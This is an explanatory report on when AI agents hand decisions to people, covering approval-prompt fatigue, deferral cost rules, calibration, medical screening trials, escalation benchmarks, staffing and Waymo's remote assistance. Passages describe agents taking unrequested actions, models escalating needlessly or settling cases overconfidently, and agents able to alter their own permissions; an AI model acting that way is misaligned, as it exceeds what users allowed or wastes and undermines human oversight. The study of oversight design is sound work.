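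In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so answering prompts seems to wear people down. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with the checker. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so users may do somewhat better on real work.

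Constant prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

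People pay more attention to some permission requests than to others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners. 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People probably overstate how careful they are, but these answers suggest that a designer should save their attention for the requests that matter.

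### A short list of acts that always need a person

The alternative is to name the few actions that always need approval and let the rest go ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions without asking, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk, irreversible or expensive ones. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, likewise recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the people who approve them.

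The insurer's list might include paying more than £50,000, accusing a claimant of fraud, cancelling a policy and changing the agents' own limits. The last is easy to forget. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home folder, because such a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

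A short list fails when an agent does something harmful that nobody thought to list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the opposite default, in which some rules block dangerous acts, others allow safe ones, and everything else goes to a person. This catches unforeseen acts but produces more prompts. If too many are mundane, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises widening the area in which the agent may act freely, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. The insurer could start a new agent with this stricter default and move to a short list once it knows what the agent usually does.

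Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to review every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Its members saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

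The unrequested actions were mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random. But the result is a problem for any list made up only of acts that need approval, since a person can approve every one of them. Some acts should be forbidden outright. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23% of practitioners said they would never let an agent delete files. The insurer could give its agents no way to delete claim records, and reserve human approval for acts that are sometimes right, such as paying a £2 million claim.

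## Algorithms that decide when to hand a case over

Of the insurer's 4,000 daily escalations, 2,500 go to people because the agent seems likely to get them wrong. The insurer therefore has to decide how likely a mistake must be before a person takes the case. A single cut-off, such as 90% confidence, treats a claim for a £100 suitcase the same as one for a £20,000 kitchen. A better rule weighs the cost of a person's time against the cost of a mistake.

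### The cost rule

Suppose the agent has a probability p of deciding a claim wrongly and a person has a probability q. A wrong decision costs the insurer L, and the person's time costs c. The expected cost is pL if the agent settles the claim and c + qL if a person does. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

p − q > c/L.

Handing a case over is worthwhile only when the agent's probability of error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of the person's time divided by the loss from an error. In the invented example, a person's time costs £12 a claim and people get 3% of claims wrong.

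| Loss from an error (L) | Time cost divided by loss (c/L) | Hand over if the agent's error probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 12% | 15% |
| £1,000 | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| £20,000 | 0.06% | about 3.1% |

On small claims, the cost of the person's time makes up most of the threshold. If an error would cost less than about £12.37, the insurer should never hand the claim over, even if the agent is certain to be wrong. On large claims, the cost of time hardly matters and the threshold falls towards 3%, but never below it, because the person would then be more likely than the agent to make a mistake. If the agent has a 1% chance of error on a £20,000 claim, the expected cost is £200, and handing the claim over would raise it to £612.

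A stakes trigger hands over large claims whatever the agent's estimate, in case that estimate is wrong. If an agent that reports a 1% chance of error is really wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss is £2,000, and a person would save the insurer almost £1,400. On these figures, the trigger pays for itself only if the agent's estimate is wrong by that much on at least about 23% of large claims. If the insurer gives large claims to its best handlers, the trigger saves money even when the agent's estimate is right. With an error rate of 0.5%, they would cost £112 a claim, compared with £200 for the agent.

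In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a threshold of this kind minimizes expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate. They treat the person's decision as correct by definition, which sets q to zero. On a £100 claim this makes little difference, lowering the threshold from 15% to 12%. On a £20,000 claim the threshold falls to 0.06%, so the agent would hand over many claims that people are more likely than the agent to get wrong.

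### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The cost rule is a form of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. The machine calculates a probability for each possible letter, then either names the most likely one or rejects the image and leaves it to someone else. If a wrong letter costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the machine should reject whenever the most likely letter has a probability below 1 − d. For example, if the probabilities are 80% for O, 15% for Q and 5% for D, naming O costs 0.2 on average, so the machine should reject the image if d is 0.1 and name O if d is 0.3. The insurer's rule is the same with d = q + c/L.

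In machine learning, *selective prediction* means letting a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers measure the result by coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, its error rate on those cases. Lowering coverage usually lowers risk, because the model answers only the cases it is surest of.

Suppose the insurer's agents would get 5,000 of the 100,000 claims wrong if they settled them all. They hand over the 4,000 claims they are least sure of, including 2,000 they would have got wrong. This lowers coverage to 96% and risk from 5% to 3.1%. The next 4,000 claims might contain only 800 errors, so handing them over as well would reduce risk to 2.4%, and each further batch would help less. If the agents' confidence were no better than chance, the first 4,000 claims would contain only about 200 errors and risk would stay at 5%. A vendor can make risk look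 low by having its model answer only the easy cases, so a buyer should insist on seeing coverage too.

### Calibration

An agent's error probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is wrong. For example, one in ten of the claims it gives a 10% chance of error should turn out wrong.

An insurer that hands over the 4,000 least certain claims only needs the agent to rank the claims correctly, but the cost rule requires accurate probabilities. An agent that always reports half the true probability would report a 6% chance of error on a £1,000 claim as 3%, which is below the threshold of 4.2%. It would then settle the claim itself at an expected cost of £60, when handing it to a person would have cost £42.

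Calibration isn't enough by itself. If an agent gets 5% of claims wrong and reports a 5% chance of error on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which claims to hand over.

The insurer can correct poor calibration by comparing past estimates with outcomes and adjusting new estimates to match. It should do this separately for each type of claim, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how readily the models escalated cases. The implied estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

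### Learning to defer

Claims handlers are better at some kinds of claim than at others, but Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, as if all cases were equally hard for people. *Learning to defer* trains a system to choose, for each case, between the model's answer and a person's. Madras and colleagues introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) as a generalization of learning to reject.

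Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which chooses between that answer and the expert's. Training looks for the pair with the lowest joint cost:

joint cost = cost of the model's errors on cases it keeps + cost of people's errors and time on cases it hands over.

The model's errors on the cases it hands over don't appear in this sum, so the model can afford to be bad at them. It should put its effort into the cases where people are weak. Suppose that half of all claims are for burst pipes and half are for theft, and that the insurer can train either of two models. These error rates are invented:

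| | Burst pipes | Theft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Generalist model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Specialist model | 2% | 30% | 16% |

People will handle the thefts whichever model the insurer uses, and they get 3% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2.5% with the specialist on burst pipes and 6.5% with the generalist, even though the generalist is the better model if it has to work alone. Choosing the specialist makes the insurer more dependent on its people, because if it later lets the specialist settle thefts as well, nearly a third of those decisions will be wrong.

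The joint cost is difficult to train on directly. Training lowers a cost by making many small changes to a model's internal numbers. A very small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the number of errors doesn't show which changes would help. Researchers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the real cost.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. For a claim that the insurer must either pay or reject, the model divides a total of 1 among "pay", "reject" and "hand over", and the system takes the option with the largest share. In the simplest version, which ignores the cost of time, the loss on each past claim is

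−log(share of the correct answer) − log(share of "hand over"),

where the second term counts only if the person decided that claim correctly. The loss falls as the correct answer's share rises. If the person was right, it also falls as the share of "hand over" rises.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each option's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right. Suppose "pay" has an 80% chance of being right, "reject" has 20%, and a person would be right 97% of the time. These add up to 197%, so the shares are 41%, 10% and 49%, and the claim goes to a person. If "pay" had a 99% chance, it would have the largest share and the agent would settle the claim. The surrogate therefore leads to the same choice as directly comparing the model's chance of being right with the person's, a property called consistency.

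That guarantee is weaker for models of limited capacity. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), this early family of surrogates lacks a property called realizable H-consistency. Roughly, even if a limited set of models contains a classifier and rejector that together make no mistakes, training on these surrogates can fail to find them. This matters because only a limited model has to specialize, since an unlimited one could be good at both burst pipes and thefts. Researchers have since found surrogates that have the property under some conditions and extended the method to several experts, so that a system could choose between experts such as a surveyor and a fraud investigator.

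### When people can't take every claim that qualifies

The cost rule assumes that the insurer can always buy another £12 of a person's time. On any given day, it can't. If 9,000 claims pass the test and there are people for only 4,000, the insurer should calculate the expected benefit of handing over each claim, (p − q)L − c, and take the 4,000 with the largest benefit. Three invented claims show how this differs from taking the least certain ones:

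| Claim | Loss from an error | Agent's error probability | Benefit of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost suitcase | £100 | 40% | £25 |
| Theft | £1,000 | 20% | £158 |
| Kitchen fire | £20,000 | 5% | £388 |

Ranking by uncertainty would put the suitcase first and the fire last, the reverse of the correct order. If claims take different amounts of time to review, the insurer should rank them by the loss avoided per hour. Reviewing a fire claim that saves £400 but takes a whole day may be worth less than reviewing ten theft claims in that time.

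The last claim on the list determines the value of a person's time. If handing over the 4,000th claim avoids £60 of expected loss, any other claim must avoid more than £60 to replace it. This has the same effect as raising the cost of time from £12 to £60, so the threshold on a £1,000 claim rises from 4.2% to 9%. The insurer could also avoid nearly £60 of losses by spending another £12 on staff, which is a good argument for hiring.

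In practice, high-stakes claims and claimants' requests take 1,500 of the 4,000 places, which leaves 2,500 to fill by ranking. Claims also arrive throughout the day, so the insurer can't wait until evening to rank them all. Instead, it can set a minimum benefit based on claims from the previous few weeks and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks.

A fixed number of places is a serious weakness when the number of difficult claims changes. After a storm, difficult claims may triple while people still receive 4,000 claims. The escalation rate stays at 4%, and the extra difficult claims become missed exceptions. The insurer should therefore watch both the escalation rate and the minimum benefit a claim needs to be handed over. A sudden rise in that minimum means that the agents are settling claims they would normally hand over. If only 3,000 claims are worth handing over on a quiet day, filling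 the other 1,000 places wastes money and may add errors.

### Evidence from medical screening

Medicine is one of the best fields for testing these methods because a biopsy or laboratory result can later show whether the AI or the clinician was right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's result or hand the case to a clinician. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic AI, so hospitals can use it with products they have bought and can't retrain.

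CoDoC learns from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. It estimates how the scores are distributed among the cases that clinicians got right and wrong, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then calculates the advantage of deferring to clinicians at each possible score, and defers wherever that advantage is positive. Smoothing the estimates made little difference with large datasets but improved results with small ones, because many different cut-offs may fit a small dataset equally well and some will fail on new patients.

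The largest test used British mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. Deferring to that process only when CoDoC recommended it cut false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers, and reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, a group in which the AI did worse than the readers.

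Handing cases over doesn't always help, as CoDoC's tuberculosis results show. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half for training and half for testing. All five systems were better than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them, raising the share of healthy people correctly cleared by between 1.7 and 5 percentage points, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. It didn't improve the two best systems. To find out whether better training would have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, and it still gained almost nothing. For those two systems, the AI's score contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better. An insurer can run the same check on old claims before building a handover system.

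These were all simulations in which CoDoC chose among opinions that clinicians had already given while reading every case. Nobody worked from a queue that CoDoC had selected.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in actual breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, a program scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after their own reading.

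Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false positives. A higher detection rate could still be misleading if the extra cancers were harmless, or if the program drew radiologists' attention away from dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result.

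The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial was designed only to test whether AI made the interval cancer rate more than 20% worse. The plausible range, from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, narrowly rules that out.

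MASAI is good evidence for using AI to decide when a second opinion is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for an arrangement like the insurer's, because a radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared anyone alone. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the cases and how much from marking suspicious areas.

A Spanish trial came closer to the insurer's arrangement. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares two methods applied to the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every examination. In the second, AI cleared the low-risk examinations alone and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for recalls.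 Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the second method. Much of the gain in detection may have come from the AI support on the examinations they did read.

England has started a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

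### Language models that decide when to ask

A mammography program produces a score that others can test and correct, whereas a language model agent more often decides for itself whether to stop and ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied this in eight models, using records of real choices, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In most tests, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, so the researchers could see how each model responded to a known chance of error.

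The models differed widely in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models tended to escalate however high the accuracy was. Bigger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same developer. On the insurer's £100 claims, the right cut-off is an accuracy of 85%, so GPT-5-mini would settle far too many claims itself, and the two models that tended to escalate regardless of accuracy would send staff far too many. An insurer's escalation rate could therefore change sharply when it replaces its model with a newer one, even if the claims stay the same.

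When the researchers gave the models no accuracy figure, they found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. They also tested some remedies, treating an error as four times as bad as an escalation. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the right choice 62% of the time. Telling it this ratio hardly helped, and neither did letting it reason at length, but doing both raised its score to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised the score from 65% to 87%.

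Further training on worked examples raised Qwen's score to 100%, even on a kind of decision that the examples didn't include. The examples taught the model to read the accuracy figure in the prompt and compare the costs, and ordinary software could do that arithmetic just as well. They didn't teach it to estimate p, which is the difficult part. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

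Agents also need to notice when they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, and annotators hid three to five necessary facts in each. One database question, for example, was about "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". Agents could ask for help, and a second language model, acting as a knowledgeable person, supplied a missing fact whenever the agent's question was specific enough.

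Four leading models of early 2026 completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the database tasks, where it uncovered 61% of the missing facts, although nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered only 14%.

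The benchmark is deliberately harsh, since an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single fact. An agent that notices each gap 61% of the time will notice all four of a task's gaps, if they are independent, only 14% of the time on a single attempt. The low completion rates exaggerate how bad the agents are at asking, and the share of gaps they noticed is a fairer measure. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for asking about the right things and not asking needlessly. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training in one of the two fields also helped in the other.

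An agent can't always ask at the beginning. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent working on an insurance file might likewise notice only halfway through that a surveyor's report is missing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as a problem of timing. A weaker model updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands over to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The best rule also accounts for what the weaker model may learn about the case by waiting a little longer. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were poorly calibrated.

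### Why a working rule can fail

All these methods have trouble catching confident errors. Suppose the insurer's agents report an error chance below 1% on 81,000 claims and get 1,000 of them wrong. The agents are overconfident, since their true error rate is 1.2%. But people get 3% of claims wrong, so lowering the threshold until these claims reach people would probably add more errors than it removed, and it would be expensive. The insurer needs other information to separate the 1,000 wrong claims from the 80,000 right ones. For example, a separate program trained on past mistakes might learn that the agents often go wrong when a policy has changed hands, even when they report a low chance of error.

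A rule can also fail because of *drift*, a change in the cases or the model after the insurer has set its thresholds. New kinds of fraud or a software update can cause it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program of the kind used in MASAI. The older version gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed. The update was mostly an improvement, but it slightly changed what a score of 10 meant, so a clinic that used the score to decide who got a second reading would have needed to check its rule again.

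Recalibrating after such a change may not take much data. A diagnostic AI became less accurate when Dvijotham and colleagues moved it to an American clinic whose patients it had not been trained on. CoDoC, tuned on cases from that clinic, still did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone, and the researchers report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. An insurer will probably need more, because its claims vary more than mammograms do.

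People's accuracy can also change, sometimes because of the rule itself. The 3% error rate might come from a time when claims handlers saw every kind of claim. Once agents settle the easy ones, people see mostly hard ones, and might get 10% of those wrong. The threshold on a £1,000 claim should then be 11.2% instead of 4.2%. If the agent has an 8% chance of error on such a claim, the old threshold sends it to a person at an expected cost of £112, when leaving it with the agent would cost an expected £80. The insurer therefore needs people's error rate on the claims they would receive. That rate may also change, since people may improve with practice on hard cases or get worse under a constant stream of them.

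Finally, the insurer soon stops collecting the data it needs. Learning to defer requires a record of what a person decided, or would have decided, on each claim. Before the insurer deploys the agents, it has such a record for every claim. Afterwards, people decide only the claims that the system hands over, so the insurer gets no new evidence of how well they would do on the others. If the system wrongly estimates that people are bad at subsidence claims, it stops sending them any, so no later human decisions can correct the error.

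Outcomes can be missing as well. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test shows whether a claim was decided correctly, and a wrongful rejection that nobody appeals looks the same in the files as a correct one. Researchers are working on the problem of missing decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training with incomplete expert decisions while controlling how much work each expert receives.

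The insurer can also collect new human decisions from its daily random sample of settled claims. If reviewers decided each claim before seeing the agent's answer, the insurer would learn how people and agents compare on claims that people don't normally see. A more senior handler would have to settle the disagreements. Data on rare claims would build up slowly, because a type that makes up 1% of settled claims would appear in the sample only about 290 times a month.

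## Working out how many people are needed

The escalation rules determine how many claims reach people each day. To turn that into a number of staff, the insurer also needs to know how long each claim takes and how many hours a day a person actually spends on claims:

people = (cases × escalation rate × handling time + audits × audit time) ÷ productive hours per person

In the invented example, 4,000 escalated claims at 12 minutes each take 800 hours. A person spends six productive hours a day on claims, so this work needs 134 people. The 960 audits, each a 6-minute review of one claim from the random sample, take another 96 hours, or 16 people, for a total of 150.

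That is the number of people needed at work on a given day. If claims arrive every day of the year and each person works 220 days, the insurer must employ about 249 people.

### What changes the total

The volume of claims matters less than it seems to, because the other terms can cancel it out. The table leaves out the audits.

| Change | Escalated claims a day | Minutes per claim | People |
|---|---|---|---|
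| None | 4,000 | 12 | 134 |
| Ten times the claims, a tenth of the escalation rate | 4,000 | 12 | 134 |
| Half the escalation rate | 2,000 | 12 | 67 |
| Half the rate, and the rest take twice as long | 2,000 | 24 | 134 |
| Half the rate, because agents learn the quick claims | 2,000 | 20 | 112 |

A better model will most likely produce the result in the last row. Suppose half of the escalated claims take 4 minutes and half take 20, for an average of 12. The agents will probably learn to settle the quick ones first, which removes half of the escalations but only a sixth of the work. If a vendor promises to halve escalations, the insurer could therefore need 67 fewer people, 22 fewer or just as many as before, and it can't tell which until it has measured how long each type of claim takes.

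Growth can also increase the number of people needed for audits. If the insurer handles a million claims a day and still samples one settled claim in a hundred, it has 9,960 audits to do. These take 166 people, more than the escalated claims take. The insurer could estimate the overall error rate with fewer audits. If the true rate is 3%, a sample of 960 usually comes within about one percentage point of it, whether it comes from 96,000 claims or 996,000. But if the sample stays the same size as volume grows, it is less likely to catch small faults. If a fault affects ten claims, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them falls from about 10% to about 1% at ten times the volume.

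Small errors in the estimates also have a large effect on staffing. Each additional percentage point in the escalation rate requires 34 more people, and each extra minute per claim requires about 11 more. An insurer that plans for a 3% escalation rate and gets 4% will have only three quarters of the people it needs for escalated claims.

### Why the average is not enough

Claims arrive throughout the day, but the calculation so far treats them as one pile that people can get through in any order. Over a ten-hour day, 400 escalated claims arrive each hour, bringing 80 hours of work, enough to keep 80 people busy. With exactly 80 people on duty, though, the queue would keep growing, because some of them have nothing to do when few claims arrive and can't get that time back when many arrive together.

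Call centers work out how much slack they need with the Erlang C formula. It assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times vary widely and that nobody gives up waiting. Let a be the number of people the work keeps busy, here 80, and c the number on duty, here 85. The first step is to find B, the share of claims that the insurer would lose if it turned away every claim that arrived when all c people were busy. A spreadsheet can do this by starting with B = 1 and replacing it c times, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to c:

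new B = aB ÷ (n + aB)

For the insurer, B comes to 0.0505. Since the insurer keeps these claims instead of turning them away, they make the queue longer for others, and the chance that a claim has to wait is higher:

chance of waiting = cB ÷ (c − a(1 − B)) = 47%

average wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (c − a) = 0.47 × 12 ÷ 5 = 1.1 minutes

The first few spare people make the most difference:

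| People on duty | Claims that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 87% | 10.4 minutes |
| 82 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 85 | 47% | 1.1 minutes |
| 90 | 20% | 14 seconds |

Having 85 people on duty for ten hours takes 850 productive hours, or 142 people instead of 134. The insurer can recover most of the extra time by having people do audits whenever no claim is waiting, which brings the total back to about 150. It then risks dropping audits first on busy days, when the agents may be making the most mistakes.

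How much slack is worth paying for depends on who is waiting. A burglary claim can usually wait until the next morning, so the insurer could leave some claims overnight and staff for the average workload. A claimant on the telephone won't wait that long, so the insurer would need more slack for calls.

Splitting the staff into specialist teams makes claims wait longer. Suppose the insurer divides its 85 people into five teams of 17, for fire, theft and so on, and each team gets a fifth of the claims. The average wait rises from about one minute to nearly nine, because a fire specialist may sit idle while theft claims wait. Specialist teams may still be worth having if they make fewer mistakes, but the insurer should train some people to work in two teams.

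### When every agent asks at once

Erlang C assumes that claims arrive independently of one another. That is reasonable for burglaries, but a single fault in the agents can send people many claims at once.

Suppose a faulty update triples the escalation rate. Now 1,200 claims arrive each hour, but 85 people can settle only 425, so the backlog grows by 775 claims an hour. If the insurer takes four hours to notice and undo the update, 3,100 claims are waiting. At the normal rate, the staff have time for only 25 extra claims an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 124 hours, or more than twelve working days. With 90 people on duty, it would take about six. The five extra people would therefore halve the recovery time, although in normal conditions they only cut the wait from a minute to 14 seconds.

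A single human worker seldom causes a surge like this. If one clerk misreads a memo and passes up twelve claims a day instead of four, the experts receive eight extra claims a day, but if 1,000 copies of one agent make the same mistake, the experts receive 8,000 extra.

The same difference appears in ordinary variation. If each claim independently had a 4% chance of escalation, the daily total would stay between about 3,880 and 4,120 on 95% of days. But if the rate itself typically moves up or down by one percentage point from day to day, because the agents share a model, instructions and data, the daily total moves by about 1,000. Independent variations partly cancel out, so they shrink relative to the total as the insurer handles more claims, but a shared cause affects a million claims in the same proportion as a hundred thousand. Human clerks' work was never perfectly independent either,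 because storms and badly worded forms affect many claims at once, but agents face these shared causes and add new ones.

Exceptions that share a cause may need only one fix. After undoing the faulty update, the insurer can run the agents again on the 3,100 waiting claims. About two-thirds are in the queue only because of the fault, so the agents should be able to settle them. That would cut the catch-up time from twelve days to about four. Rerunning the agents doesn't work after a storm, because the extra claims are themselves hard to settle.

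The insurer can also handle urgent claims first. Suppose one escalated claim in ten is urgent, such as one from a family whose house is uninhabitable. On a normal day, with 85 people on duty, urgent claims would wait about 4 seconds on average and the others 75 seconds. During the faulty update, urgent claims would still wait only about 12 seconds, while the queue of other claims kept growing. Priority is therefore most valuable in a surge, but it requires agents that can tell which claims are urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer comparing the company's agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

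### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company directed its fleet to pull over and park as the blackout went on.

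Stopping is usually safe for a self-driving car that is unsure, but when many cars stop at once, they block the road, including for one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a comment that clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars before others, which is hard for a remote help system that treats each car independently. An insurer has a similar problem if it holds payment on doubtful claims by default. Holding one payment for a day does little harm, but holding 8,000 after a flood could leave a whole town without money for repairs.

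Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's own account, quoted in the thread *Waymo lessons from the PG&E outage in San Francisco*, supports this. The company said that it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them to match its current scale. As a fleet grows, the same rule can produce more requests than the staff can answer.

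Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This costs much less than keeping enough people on duty for the worst day of the year, but it also removes a human check from those crossings, so it is an improvement only if the cars' own decisions are good. It also prepares the fleet for a repeat of the last emergency, and the next one may be different. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require some proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The equivalent for an insurer would be a drill in which it triples escalations for an hour and measures the effect on the queue.

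### Waymo's assistants and cars

Waymo's staffing figures are among the few that a company has published for people who handle exceptions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants answer when a car requests information, and the car can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The 70 include a team based in the United States that handles harder jobs, such as coordinating with emergency services after a crash.

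Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives 43 cars per assistant, but the 3,000 include cars that are charging, being cleaned or waiting for work. The distance driven gives a better estimate. The fleet covers over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. At 25 miles an hour, also a guess, the figure is 14 per assistant.

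None of these ratios gives the escalation rate. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If a request takes one minute, 70 people could answer at most 4,200 an hour, so the published figures are consistent with anything from almost no requests to nearly two per ride. Only Waymo can give the actual rate, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

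The same investigation found that half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and that they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also cites a federal inquiry into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A ratio of cars to people doesn't measure how often assistants make such mistakes.

Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from February, and cites a report that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, Waymo would then need about 467 assistants on duty at all times. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the assistant time each car needs by 85%.

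Regulators can also set a ratio. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule. That ratio was the minimum the authorities would accept, so it doesn't measure how much help the cars needed.

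### Fan-out

Researchers who study how one person supervises several robots call the number of robots she can keep working her *fan-out*. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work well without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long she needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For example, if each robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of an operator's time, the operator can serve five others while one works, so she can handle six in total.

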